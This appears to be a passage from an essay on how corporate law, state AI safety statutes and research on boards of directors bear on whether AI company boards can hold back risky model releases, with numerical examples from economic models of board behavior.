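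The case was also unusual in two ways that helped the stockholders. Oracle had to prove that its investigators were independent, whereas stockholders usually have to give reasons to think that directors aren't. Strine also thought that having a company sue a friend was harder than turning down a friend's proposal, and a director who opposes releasing a model only has to turn down a proposal.

### How SB 21 made independence harder to challenge

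In March 2025 Delaware changed its rules with a law called SB 21, which created safe harbors. These are procedures that protect a deal from most legal challenges even when an executive or a controlling stockholder has a personal interest in it. Potter Anderson, a law firm that represented the state in defending the law, says legislators acted amid concerns that companies might move their legal homes elsewhere.

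SB 21 also made it harder to challenge the impartiality of directors at listed companies. If the board has found that a director meets the exchange's tests, a court must now apply a "heightened" presumption that she is impartial about any transaction to which she isn't a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome it. Under the amended statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a nomination by someone with an interest in the deal is not by itself evidence of bias. A relationship counts against a director's impartiality if it is "familial, financial, professional, employment, or other" and likely to impair her judgment. The word "other" could include friendship, but a shared opinion is hard to call a relationship.

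The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in February 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026), the court rejected arguments that the law was unconstitutional because it took power from the Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, and because it eliminated stockholders' existing claims.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Ayers v. Foley* (2026) was the first decision to apply the new presumption. A stockholder of Fidelity National Financial objected to a $50 million stock award for its founder and chairman, William Foley. Three of the directors whose independence he questioned served with Foley on other boards and owned small stakes in the same Las Vegas hockey team. The judge, Lori Will, held that these ties were too slight to overcome the presumption. Delaware courts have given more weight to joint ownership of an airplane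 because, as the law firm Morris James explains, it can take enough planning to suggest "a continuing, close personal friendship."

Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* that Will applied the presumption beyond the safe harbors, to questions of independence across Delaware law.

The safe harbors have limits. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, Will (2026) considered a chief executive who leaked confidential information to his father's company, which then bid for the company he ran. The board found out and suspended him, but later let him see sensitive material again. Will refused to apply the safe harbors at that early stage because the stockholders had plausibly alleged gross negligence. She still dismissed the claims against five of the seven directors, because they had no personal stake in the deal, nobody had accused them of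 bad faith, and the company's charter protected them from paying damages for carelessness.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company believes that delay is more dangerous than speed, and wants a director who agrees. He picks a retired physicist who has argued this in print for ten years. She has never worked for the company, has no relatives there, owns none of its shares and first met him at her interview. She passes the exchange's tests. A stockholder who challenged her independence in a Delaware court could point to no tie except her nomination, which isn't enough. She could support the chief executive in every vote for a decade and still count as independent. A founder who feared AI could just as easily appoint a physicist who shared his fears.

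It is hard to see how the law could do otherwise, since directors ought to believe in their company's strategy and a judge would have no good way to decide how much agreement is too much. A court would probably never reach that question in a dispute about releasing a model. Independence matters most in court when an executive or a large stockholder stands to gain something that other stockholders don't, such as a pay award. A profitable release benefits stockholders generally, so a court would normally treat it as an ordinary business decision and leave it to the board.

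### What the balancing duty adds

The law requires a director of a public benefit corporation to balance profit with the public's interest, so she doesn't have to present concern for the public as concern for profit, as Ford should have done. But it gives her great freedom in how she balances them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026), she has done her duty if her decision was informed and disinterested and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

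In July 2026, the Court of Chancery held that directors who sell control of a public benefit corporation have no duty to seek the best price reasonably available, as directors of an ordinary company do. Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* (2026) describes the case, which concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students and had run short of cash. The court dismissed the stockholders' claims but left open whether judges should look more closely at how such directors balance competing interests in a sale.

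If directors may accept a lower price for the whole company, they can presumably hold back a profitable model too. But the same standard protects directors who release it, if they have studied the risks, have no conflict of interest, and reach a conclusion that some sensible person could share. Since experts disagree widely about the dangers of AI, almost any decision about a release will meet that last condition.

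Few people can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), directors owe outsiders no duty based on those outsiders' interest in the public benefit, so someone harmed by a model couldn't sue the directors for failing to weigh that harm. Delaware Statutes' *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* limits such suits to stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

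A listing on a stock exchange makes these suits much easier to bring. In a private company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would need $10 billion in shares. In a listed one, a few stockholders who cared about safety could pool $2 million. They would still have to show that no sensible person would have approved the directors' decision. Delaware law also lets a company shield its directors from damages for failing to balance competing interests, unless they had a conflict of interest. The stockholders' best hope would be a court order against a particular decision.

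Outsiders may not even learn how the board weighed the interests. A public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but under the Delaware Code it must make the report public only if its charter or bylaws require it. A government can get firmer promises by negotiating for them, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did with OpenAI in 2025.

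### The duty to oversee safety

Directors can also breach their duty by failing to watch for serious problems. Under *In re Caremark*, a Delaware decision from 1996, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such problems to the board, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. For many years, courts dismissed almost all stockholder claims of this kind at an early stage.

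*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave them more hope. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's case go ahead because the board apparently had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Strine, by then the state's chief justice, wrote the opinion. He also doubted that one director could judge the chief executive impartially, because the chief executive's family had supported the director's career and helped get a college building named after him.

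By the same reasoning, the board of an AI company would take a legal risk if it never asked about catastrophic harm. But a board can meet this duty without being especially cautious. If it has a safety committee that receives and discusses regular reports, its directors have probably done what *Caremark* requires, even if they then approve a dangerous model.

To win damages, stockholders have to show bad faith, which Will called a "high hurdle" in *Ayers*. The directors must have known, or had every reason to know, that their conduct was legally improper. In *Dodiya*, recklessness about a known leak wasn't enough to sustain the claims against most of the directors. Any damages would go to the company for its own losses, so a disaster that harmed only people outside the company might leave stockholders with nothing to claim.

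Directors have great freedom to take risks, but they may not knowingly approve a violation of the law, even if they expect it to be profitable. Their duty therefore becomes much stricter once a legislature has turned a safety promise into a legal requirement.

### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The law also prohibits companies from making materially misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, and it protects employees who report serious dangers.

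SB 53's $1 million penalty is small next to what a major release can earn, but the law may have more effect inside the boardroom. Without it, a pro-safety director who objects to a release has to persuade colleagues who may not share her view of AI risk. Under SB 53, if the release would violate the company's framework, she can tell them it would be illegal. A pro-acceleration director has as much reason as anyone to listen, because knowingly approving a violation could expose him to a claim of bad faith.

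But SB 53 lets companies decide what to promise. It doesn't define how much risk is acceptable or when a company must stop, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promised in January to hold back any model that failed a certain test couldn't ignore a failure in October, but it could rewrite the test. SB 53 may also encourage vague promises, because a company can hardly violate a commitment to "strongly consider" a pause. Companies can also keep their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents, as OpenAI does, and California may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

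New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too will have to publish frameworks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. No other state required such audits when Illinois passed the law. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its word, and audits could help with this problem, which the other laws mostly don't address. An auditor could check whether Anthropic prepared the risk assessments its policy calls for. It would be harder to check whether Anthropic was right to believe that a competitor was close behind, and its promise to delay can depend on that belief.

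### What investors can enforce

Companies that sell securities also have to be truthful with investors. The main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false or misleading statements about something a reasonable investor would consider important. If a company told investors that it tested every model according to its framework when it knew it hadn't, both the investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission could sue.

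A promise about the future is harder to challenge. It is fraudulent if the company never meant to keep it, but not if the company made it sincerely and later changed its mind. Courts also tend to treat broad ethical statements as aspirations. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted the company's ethics code and later resigned for violating it. Stockholders sued, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017, calling the code "inherently aspirational." A safety framework with specific tests and thresholds is more definite, so investors would have a better case if a company misrepresented whether it was following one.

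Investors would also have to show that the deception cost them money, usually because the share price fell when the truth came out. If a company broke a safety promise and the release succeeded, the price might rise instead. Investors would then have no losses to recover, even if the company had lied to them and put other people in danger.

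## How agreement with the chief executive changes what directors learn and challenge

Delaware's courts and the stock exchanges look at a director's ties to the chief executive and pay little attention to whether she shares his opinions. Shared opinions can still affect how well she does her job, because the chief executive can consider what directors are likely to do with information when he decides what to tell them. Many outside directors have full-time jobs elsewhere and depend on him for much of what they know about the company, and they can't object to a problem they don't know about.

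### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

A board both advises and supervises the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, pointed out that these two jobs can conflict. The board does both better when it is well informed, but the chief executive wants only the advice.

In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the company's options that the directors may not know, and decides whether to tell them. The board then decides how closely to monitor him. If the monitoring succeeds, the directors take over the decision; otherwise he keeps control and they can only advise him. He dislikes losing control, partly because his staff may respect him less if they find out. An independent board monitors harder, and anything he tells it makes the monitoring more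 effective. They conclude that he will keep his information from a board that is too independent, so shareholders may do better with a friendlier one.

Some invented numbers show how this could work at an AI company. Tests reveal a serious flaw in a new model, and at first only the chief executive knows. The directors' advice on handling the flaw would be worth 10 to him, but he would lose 30 if they stopped the release. A friendly board would stop the release 30% of the time if it knew about the flaw, and 10% of the time if it didn't, on general suspicion. For a strict board, the figures would be 70% and 20%.

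If the chief executive tells the friendly board about a flaw in a model, the chance that it stops him rises by 20 percentage points. He loses 6 on average from this, less than the board's advice is worth, so he tells it. If he told the strict board, the chance would rise by 50 points and he would lose 15 on average, so he keeps quiet. The friendly board therefore stops 30% of flawed models, and the strict board stops only 20%.

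The strict board does badly here only because it is uninformed. If its members had a 50% chance of hearing about a flaw from someone else, such as the company's safety staff or an outside tester, they would stop 45% of flawed models. With these numbers, a strict board does better than a friendly one when that chance is above 20%.

A board is friendly in this sense if it agrees with the chief executive, whether they both favor speed or caution. A chief executive who wants to move fast can safely show worrying test results to a pro-acceleration board, which will seldom act on them. He has a reason to show the same results to a pro-safety board late, or in a reassuring summary. (When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they said he had not been consistently candid with them.) A cautious chief executive would talk about risks most freely with a pro-safety board. He might hesitate to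 tell a pro-acceleration board how close a rival was, in case it insisted on an early release.

Disagreement can also make a board's advice less useful. In an extension of their model, Adams and Ferreira found that directors whose goals are closer to the chief executive's give better advice because they have less reason to slant it. A chief executive who thinks a pro-safety director exaggerates every danger may ignore her when the danger is real.

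Adams and Ferreira also considered countries such as Germany, where one board manages the company and another supervises it. If one group advises the chief executive and another monitors him, he can speak freely to his advisers, and the company can make the monitors more independent without losing good advice. They suggest that an American board can partly separate the two jobs by using committees. An AI company could have a separate committee oversee safety, but the chief executive would gain little by confiding in it, so it would need its own sources of information.

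Researchers rarely see what chief executives leave out, so it is hard to know how often chief executives hold back in this way. Westphal (1999), in *Collaboration in the Boardroom*, surveyed 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors and found that they exchanged advice more often when they had social ties. That fits the theory, but friends also talk more for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

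### How success lets a chief executive weaken his board

In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders choose the board, but in many companies the chief executive has a say. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, tried to explain why boards he helps choose often still supervise him well. In their model, the company's early results give the directors an idea of how able he is. He and the directors then bargain, openly or tacitly, over his pay and over who will fill vacancies on the board. His bargaining power comes from how much better he seems than anyone who might succeed him. Later the directors can, with some effort, learn more about his ability and replace him if they don't like what they find. More independent directors are more willing to investigate.

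For example, the directors may think their chief executive is worth 100 to the company and his best available successor 90. They may also think an independent colleague would be worth 30, because she would catch expensive mistakes. If he threatens to leave unless they give the seat to his friend, they should let him go, since they would lose 10 by replacing him and 30 by giving in. After an excellent year, they may think he is worth 150. They would then lose 60 by replacing him, so they give his friend the seat.

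Excellent results at an AI company mostly show that its chief executive can build and sell models. Directors learn much less from them about how he would handle a catastrophic risk, but the results give him more influence over who fills every board seat, including those meant for pro-safety directors. A chief executive who favors speed could therefore replace cautious directors most easily after a run of successes, when the company may also have its most powerful models. A poor year would give the board more power, but a company that has fallen behind its rivals has more to lose from a delay.

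A pro-safety chief executive could use his bargaining power in the same way, filling the board with people who share his fears and trust him to address those fears. These directors would be pro-safety by any definition, but they might rarely check his work.

Research supports some of the model's predictions. Hermalin and Weisbach's survey, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (2003), reports strong evidence that companies tend to add independent directors after poor results and that boards become less independent the longer a chief executive stays. It also reports good evidence that a more independent board is more likely to dismiss a chief executive whose company does badly.

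In the model, the directors and the chief executive decide between them who joins the board. Where a trust or foundation appoints the directors, the chief executive has to persuade that body instead. Its members may be less afraid of losing him if they have no money in the company, but they may also believe that the company's mission depends on him.

### Why disagreement can make a director investigate

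Disagreement can leave directors worse informed, but it can also make them work harder, as *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) shows. In its model, a decision maker relies on an adviser for evidence. The two want the same outcome but start with different beliefs about how to get it. The adviser decides how much effort to put into finding evidence and then whether to reveal what she finds, but she can't falsify it.

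An AI company's chief executive could be the decision maker and a director the adviser. The decision is how long to postpone a release. He thinks no delay is necessary, while she thinks the model needs two more months of safety work. Each admits that their own estimate could easily be off by two months in either direction. They measure the harm from a wrong decision by the square of the error, so releasing two months too early counts as a harm of 4. She can try to obtain a test result about as reliable as their initial estimates, so each of them would move halfway towards it.

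If their starting beliefs are d months apart and everyone will see the result, its value to her is:

value of a result = 2 + d² − (d/2)²

The 2 comes from reducing uncertainty, since the test cuts the average squared error from 4 to 2. The rest comes from persuasion. Without the test, she expects the chief executive's decision to be wrong by d months. With it, she expects his error to be half that, because she thinks she is right and expects the evidence to support her, just as he expects it to support him. A director who agrees with him gains 2 from a result. One whose view differs from his by two months gains 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, so she will put more effort into getting one.

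But the director may not reveal everything she finds. Suppose the test suggests releasing two months ahead of schedule. If she tells the chief executive, he will move halfway toward that date and release one month early. The result moves her halfway too, from wanting a two-month delay to wanting no delay. If she says nothing, he will keep to the schedule, as she now wants, so she has a reason to hide the result.

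He can work this out too. If he thinks there was an even chance that she obtained a result, he will treat her silence as mild evidence that the model is safe and, with these numbers, release it about nine days early. Che and Kartik call this "prejudice". The adviser can avoid it only by producing evidence, which gives her another reason to look for it. They prove that a decision maker who wants to get the answer right should choose an adviser who disagrees at least slightly, because a small disagreement leads to very little hiding and the extra effort it produces is worth having.

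A director can also differ from the chief executive in her priorities, like Rogoff's strict central banker. Che and Kartik found that different priorities alone give an adviser no extra reason to investigate when everyone will see the result. She and the chief executive already agree about the facts, so she doesn't expect the evidence to change his mind in her favor. The table applies their formula to five directors. The second column shows how much more delay each director would want than the chief executive, even if the two agreed completely about the evidence.

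| Delay she expects to be necessary, compared with the chief executive | Extra delay she wants because of her priorities | Value to her of a test result |
|---|---|---|
| Same | None | 2 |
| Same | 1 month | 2 |
| 2 months more | None | 5 |
| 2 months more | 1 month | 7 |
| 2 months less | 1 month | 3 |

The director in the fourth row expects more danger than the chief executive does and cares more about it. Che and Kartik call such a person a "zealot", and she has the most reason to investigate. The director in the last row also cares more about harm than the chief executive does, but she considers this model safer than he does, so she suspects that a test would only weaken her case for caution.

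Selectors who want a pro-safety director should therefore be clear about why they want her. If she gives more weight to harm than the executives do, she may vote for a costly delay that they would reject, which makes the company's safety promise credible. If she thinks harm is more likely than they do, she has a stronger reason to read the safety evaluations closely. Many candidates probably differ from the executives in both ways, but a selector who asks only whether someone is "concerned about AI" won't learn whether one or both apply.

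By the same logic, a lone pro-acceleration director on a cautious board would have the most reason to look for evidence that a safeguard was unnecessary. When all the directors agree with the chief executive, whether they favor caution or acceleration, none of them expects to change anyone's mind.

Letting the director decide can make her less diligent. If she could set the length of the delay herself, she would no longer have to persuade anyone, and a test result would be worth 2 to her instead of 5. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision maker benefits from an adviser's disagreement only by keeping the final say. The drawback at an AI company is that a director who can only persuade may find the evidence and still lose the argument.

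In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser can find evidence through his own effort, while the directors in Adams and Ferreira's model depend on what the chief executive chooses to tell them. The second assumption seems more accurate for most AI companies, where employees test unreleased models on the company's own computers. A director who disagrees with the chief executive will want more information than a friendly one, but she may learn less unless she can talk to those employees directly or commission outside tests.

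### When independent directors improve a company's results

Hermalin and Weisbach's survey covered a series of studies that compared the share of outside directors with profits or market value, and found no sign that companies with more outside directors did better. We would expect them to do better if independence reliably improved directors' work. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) reached the same conclusion for large American companies. Unprofitable companies tended to make their boards more independent, but there was no evidence that this improved their performance.

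Such comparisons are hard to interpret because, as Hermalin and Weisbach stress, a company's results also influence who joins its board. If struggling companies appoint more independent directors, those directors will look less effective than they are. Still, outside directors seem to affect particular decisions, including acquisitions, executive pay and whether to replace the chief executive.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) avoided much of this problem in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* In the early 2000s, new American rules forced some companies to add outside directors whether or not the companies were in trouble. The companies' results improved if outsiders could easily learn about the business, and got worse if they couldn't. To estimate how easily outsiders could learn about a company, the study used the number of financial analysts following it, how far their forecasts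 differed and how accurate the forecasts were.

This is roughly what the friendly-board model predicts. It also suggests that an AI company can't improve its oversight much just by adding outsiders. Anyone can test an AI model once it is on sale, but the board has to decide whether to release it while most of the evidence is still inside the company. However, the study measured financial performance, and a board that hurts profits could still improve safety.

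### What happens when chief executives influence appointments

Chief executives have often taken part in choosing the directors who supervise them. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* compared companies where the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or that had no such committee, with other companies. The first group appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. When they did appoint an independent director, their share prices reacted less favorably than those of the other companies. Investors apparently cared about who chose the director as well as whether the director met the formal definition of independence.

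*Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) studied stock analysts who became independent directors of companies they used to cover. Their recommendations provide a rare record of what directors thought about a company before they joined its board. 82% of these analysts' recommendations were to buy, compared with 57% for other analysts. Optimists might simply be more willing to join a company's board. Special insight is an unlikely explanation for their optimism, because the analysts who became directors had performed worse than their peers. The companies that appointed them were more likely than others to have managers on the nominating committee.

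Appointing these analysts is the closest thing in ordinary business to screening directors for their beliefs. They had no disqualifying ties, and the companies could read their opinions before inviting them. An AI company can do the same with people who write about AI. If it chooses someone who has spent years praising its approach to safety, that director may be both pro-safety and a cheerleader for the company.

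The largest body of evidence concerns co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the current chief executive took office. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen studied about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of a company's directors were independent, but 47% had joined under the current chief executive.

They first measured how much poor shareholder returns raised a chief executive's chance of losing his job. This link was almost two-thirds weaker when the co-opted share of the board was one standard deviation (32 percentage points) above average, and it nearly disappeared if every director was co-opted. The same increase in co-option went with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year, but his pay was no more closely tied to results. Companies with more co-opted boards also invested about 3% more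 in physical assets, although this result did not hold when they adjusted for industry trends in a different way.

Coles and colleagues found that formal independence explained little once they took into account co-option, meaning that a director had joined under the current chief executive. Co-opted independent directors seemed to monitor him no better than other co-opted directors did. Independent directors who were already there when he arrived made up about a third of the average board. Boards with more of these directors dismissed the chief executive more readily after poor returns, even though most of them had presumably helped to hire him.

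These figures have weaknesses. Companies rarely admit that they fired someone, so the study counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced, which must include some people who chose to leave. A very good chief executive may also stay long enough for many new directors to join, and deserve to keep the job after a bad year. The study tried to allow for this by removing the part of co-option that length of service explains, and the main result remained.

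It also used the new rules that Duchin and colleagues relied on. Companies without an independent majority complied by appointing new directors, who all counted as co-opted because they joined under the current chief executive. A reform meant to make boards more independent thus also increased the share of co-opted directors. The results for these companies were largely in line with the rest, which makes it more likely that co-option itself weakens monitoring.

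However, co-option measures only whether a director joined after the chief executive took office, not why she goes easy on him. She may be grateful for the job or afraid of losing it, or he may have picked her because she thinks as he does. The measure also works badly for a company still run by its founder, since nearly every director arrived after he did. It would count a director elected by an independent trust as co-opted, just like one of the founder's old friends. For AI companies, it is more useful to know who chose a director than when she joined.

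### Friendship and shared politics

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, looked for social ties between directors and chief executives, such as having gone to the same university. Of the boards they studied, 87% were independent by the usual definition, but only 62% were independent when social ties counted too. Boards that met this stricter definition paid their chief executives less, tied their pay more closely to results and were quicker to dismiss them for poor performance.

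Two people who share a university or home town may also share opinions, so it is hard to tell whether friendship or agreement makes a director lenient. *Birds of a Feather* (Lee, Lee and Nagarajan, 2014) came closer to measuring agreement by using political donations to compare the views of chief executives and independent directors at 2,695 American companies between 1996 and 2009. Companies where the two were politically closer were less profitable and had lower market values. Their boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed badly, and accounting fraud was more common.

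None of the usual legal tests would have detected this. If a shared outlook on taxes and government makes directors less critical of a chief executive, a shared outlook on AI could plausibly have a stronger effect, because it bears directly on the decisions directors make. But people who give to the same party often move in the same circles, so friendship may explain part of the effect the study found. Struggling companies might also attract like-minded directors for reasons the researchers couldn't observe.

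A board's own ideology can also matter, apart from how closely it matches the chief executive's. In *Political Ideology of the Board and CEO Dismissal Following Financial Misconduct*, Park, Boeker and Gomulya (2020) also used donations to measure ideology, and found that conservative boards were more likely than liberal ones to dismiss the chief executive after misconduct came to light. They connect this with psychological research suggesting that conservatives tend to hold individuals responsible, while liberals give more weight to circumstances. Directors who see the same evidence may therefore disagree about whether anyone should be dismissed.

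Party donations are a poor guide to what a director thinks about AI. Politicians in both main American parties have called for stricter rules on AI, and others in both parties have opposed them. Two directors who support opposing parties may agree entirely about how fast to build AI. Business people also donate to gain access, sometimes to both parties, and many directors have no public record of donations.

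A gift to a group set up to promote or fight AI regulation is much better evidence, because the donor has paid to influence the question at issue. But it shows what law she wants, not necessarily what she would do on a board without that law. She might want a rule that slowed every company down and still refuse to let her own company slow down alone. The donation studies could also compare thousands of companies, while only a handful develop the most advanced AI, too few for that kind of statistical test even with a perfect measure of directors' beliefs.

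### How often boards openly disagree with the chief executive

A quiet board may not be a captured one, since open disagreement may be rare on most boards. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) draws on minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed. On 99% of the issues, the directors had just one option to accept or reject.

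The boards were more active than the first figure suggests. They asked for further information on 8% of the issues and took some initiative on another 8%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive. Minutes also leave out a good deal. A chief executive who hears privately that the directors dislike a plan may change or drop it before the meeting, and directors may have arguments that are never recorded. Government-linked companies in one country may not be typical, but few researchers have seen the minutes of ordinary companies.

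Open disagreement is so rare that outsiders would need to watch a board for a long time to learn much from its votes. If an ordinary board disagrees with the chief executive on 2.5% of issues and an unusually tough one on 5%, the ordinary board has a 36% chance of agreeing on 40 issues in a row, and the tough board has a 13% chance. Forty unanimous decisions are therefore less than three times as likely from the ordinary board, and an AI company may take years to make 40 important decisions about releases.

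Being shown only one option is a bigger obstacle for a pro-safety director. If management asks the board to approve a release next week, she can vote against it, but she may not know that the safety staff had suggested a release in two months with stronger safeguards. Outsiders could judge how closely she was looking better from her requests for information than from her votes, but companies almost never publish those requests.

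## How boards of like-minded people reach decisions

Directors can agree with one another without agreeing with the chief executive. For example, a trust might fill a board with people who all think AI development should slow down and who all distrust a chief executive who wants to move quickly. Whether directors agree with the chief executive affects what they hear and how hard they question it. Boards normally discuss a decision and then take a majority vote, so agreement among the directors affects how they use that information.

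### How discussion makes a like-minded group more extreme

People who lean the same way on a question tend to lean further that way after discussing it together, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested it on 63 people in Colorado. Residents of Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants gave their opinions privately before and after. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

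One explanation is that members of a like-minded group hear a one-sided set of arguments. Suppose each of six directors knows two reasons to delay a model that none of the others know, and all six know the same one reason to release it. After they share their reasons at a meeting, each director knows twelve reasons to delay and still only one to release.

The other explanation is that people want their colleagues to think well of them. A director may believe she is the most worried person on the board, discover that three others worry more, and adjust her position to match theirs. On a board chosen for its concern about AI, a director who argues that a model is safe enough may fear that her colleagues will think she hasn't understood the problem.

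A board can be right to take a more extreme view after its members talk. Suppose five directors start out thinking a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each then finds evidence that makes her 60% confident that it is unsafe. After sharing what they found, they should be about 88% confident if their five pieces of evidence are unrelated, but still only 60% confident if they all read the same report. They may treat five people's agreement as five pieces of evidence when it is only one. This mistake is more likely when a selector finds directors through a single network, since those directors have probably read the same papers and talked to the same experts.

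Discussion tends to strengthen whichever way directors already lean on the question in front of them, so it won't necessarily make a worried board more cautious. Directors who fear AI but think a careful company has to stay ahead of its rivals may lean towards releasing a model, and discussion would then strengthen that preference.

Other kinds of discussion can have the opposite effect. The political scientist James Fishkin brings together people with different views and gives them balanced evidence. At one of his events, support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40% (Colorado Politics, 2026). A like-minded board could copy part of this approach by hearing from outside testers and asking someone to present the best case against its usual view.

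### Polarization on company boards

The people in Colorado were ordinary citizens discussing politics, with no power to decide anything. Zhu (2013), in *Group polarization on corporate boards*, looked for the same effect in directors' decisions about acquisitions. A company that buys another usually pays a premium over the target's market value. Zhu used the premiums directors had seen on other boards to estimate what premium they favored before their discussion. When the estimate was high, the board tended to approve an even higher premium, and when it was low, the board tended to approve an even lower one.

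Zhu's dissertation, *Group Polarization on Corporate Boards*, used records of decisions that directors of Fortune 500 companies had experienced between 1991 and 2006. A related study, *Group Polarization in Board Decisions About CEO Compensation*, found the same pattern in chief executives' pay from 1995 to 2006. Neither relied on recordings of board meetings, so the directors' opinions before the discussion are inferred from their past. The evidence would be stronger if someone had first asked the directors what they thought, as the researchers in Colorado did.

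Zhu found that polarization was weaker when directors in the minority had more experience with the kind of decision at hand. It was also weaker when directors were demographically similar, perhaps because people listen more readily to a dissenter who otherwise resembles them. So differences in age, sex and background don't protect a board from polarization if its members think alike.

Polarization was stronger on boards with more influence over management. This complicates the case for relying on a powerful board to enforce safety promises, because the boards most able to act on their shared opinions may also be the most likely to make them more extreme.

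### How a shared mission can keep directors working

One advantage of shared belief is that people work harder for a cause they support. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021) studied American officials who manage government contracts. Most of these officials keep their jobs when the president changes, so the researchers could compare the same person's work under presidents of their own party and the other party.

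Contracts went further over budget when the official in charge was politically at odds with the administration. The difference was 8% of the average overrun, so if contracts typically ran $100,000 over budget, a misaligned official's would run about $108,000 over. These officials didn't change how they chose contractors or what kinds of contracts they used. The extra overruns arose later, while they were supervising the work. Surveys of government employees also pointed to a loss of morale. Spenkuch and colleagues therefore think the officials were less motivated, and found no sign of deliberate obstruction in the contracts the officials awarded.

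An outside director has even more freedom to do the job badly. She receives the same fee whether she studies a 200-page safety evaluation or reads only the summary, and hardly anyone will know which she did. If she believes that a mistake could kill people, she has a reason to read the whole thing. She may also call the safety staff or spend a weekend preparing for a vote. Such a belief could matter most for trustees and nonprofit directors who have no financial stake in the company's success.

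This is compatible with Che and Kartik's finding that disagreement makes an adviser work harder, because the adviser in their model shares the decision maker's goal. Directors can likewise share a mission and still disagree about whether a particular AI model is dangerous, so both the shared mission and the disagreement give them reason to work.

The contract officials' job was to carry out the administration's policies, whereas a director sometimes has to obstruct management's plans. A director devoted to the company may work hard to defend its releases. A pro-safety director who decides the company has abandoned its mission may lose heart or resign, just when her vote is most likely to matter.

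### Why a divided board may keep a chief executive nobody wants

Appointing directors with opposing views can remedy one-sided discussion, but if they expect to keep disagreeing, the board can become unable to act. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) cites a survey in which 67% of directors reported that their boards had been unable to decide some issues. In the paper's model, directors may keep a chief executive they all want to replace.

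Suppose a board has a pro-safety camp and a pro-acceleration camp of equal size, so neither can replace the chief executive without the other's support. Both camps consider him worthless. The table shows how much two possible successors would be worth to each camp per year.

| Chief executive | Worth to the pro-safety camp | Worth to the pro-acceleration camp |
|---|---|---|
| Current one | 0 | 0 |
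| Candidate available this year | 4 | 6 |
| Candidate available next year | 10 | 5 |

Both camps would be better off this year with the first candidate than with the current chief executive. But if they hire that candidate, the pro-acceleration camp will refuse to switch to the second one next year, because it would get 5 instead of 6. If they keep the current chief executive, it will agree to the switch, because it would get 5 instead of 0. Over two years the pro-safety camp gets 4 + 4 = 8 by hiring now and 0 + 10 = 10 by waiting, so it votes against the first candidate even though it prefers that candidate to the current chief executive.

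The directors keep the bad chief executive because he will be easy to replace later. Directors who cared only about this year would hire the first candidate, so Donaldson and colleagues conclude that long terms on a board can make deadlock worse. They see something similar in Uber's 2017 search for a chief executive. According to press reports at the time, some people argued that Travis Kalanick, a director who had run the company, would prefer a weak successor because that would improve his chances of a comeback.

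A board with a like-minded majority avoids deadlock because the majority knows it will get its way next year too. But it will also impose its preferences when they are bad for shareholders. Donaldson and colleagues find that shareholders do better with a mixed board if directors' biases are small and with a like-minded one if they are large. The gap between directors who think AI could kill everyone and directors who think delay is the real danger is surely large. A selector who put equal numbers of each on a board might get deadlock without much of the benefit of hearing both sides.

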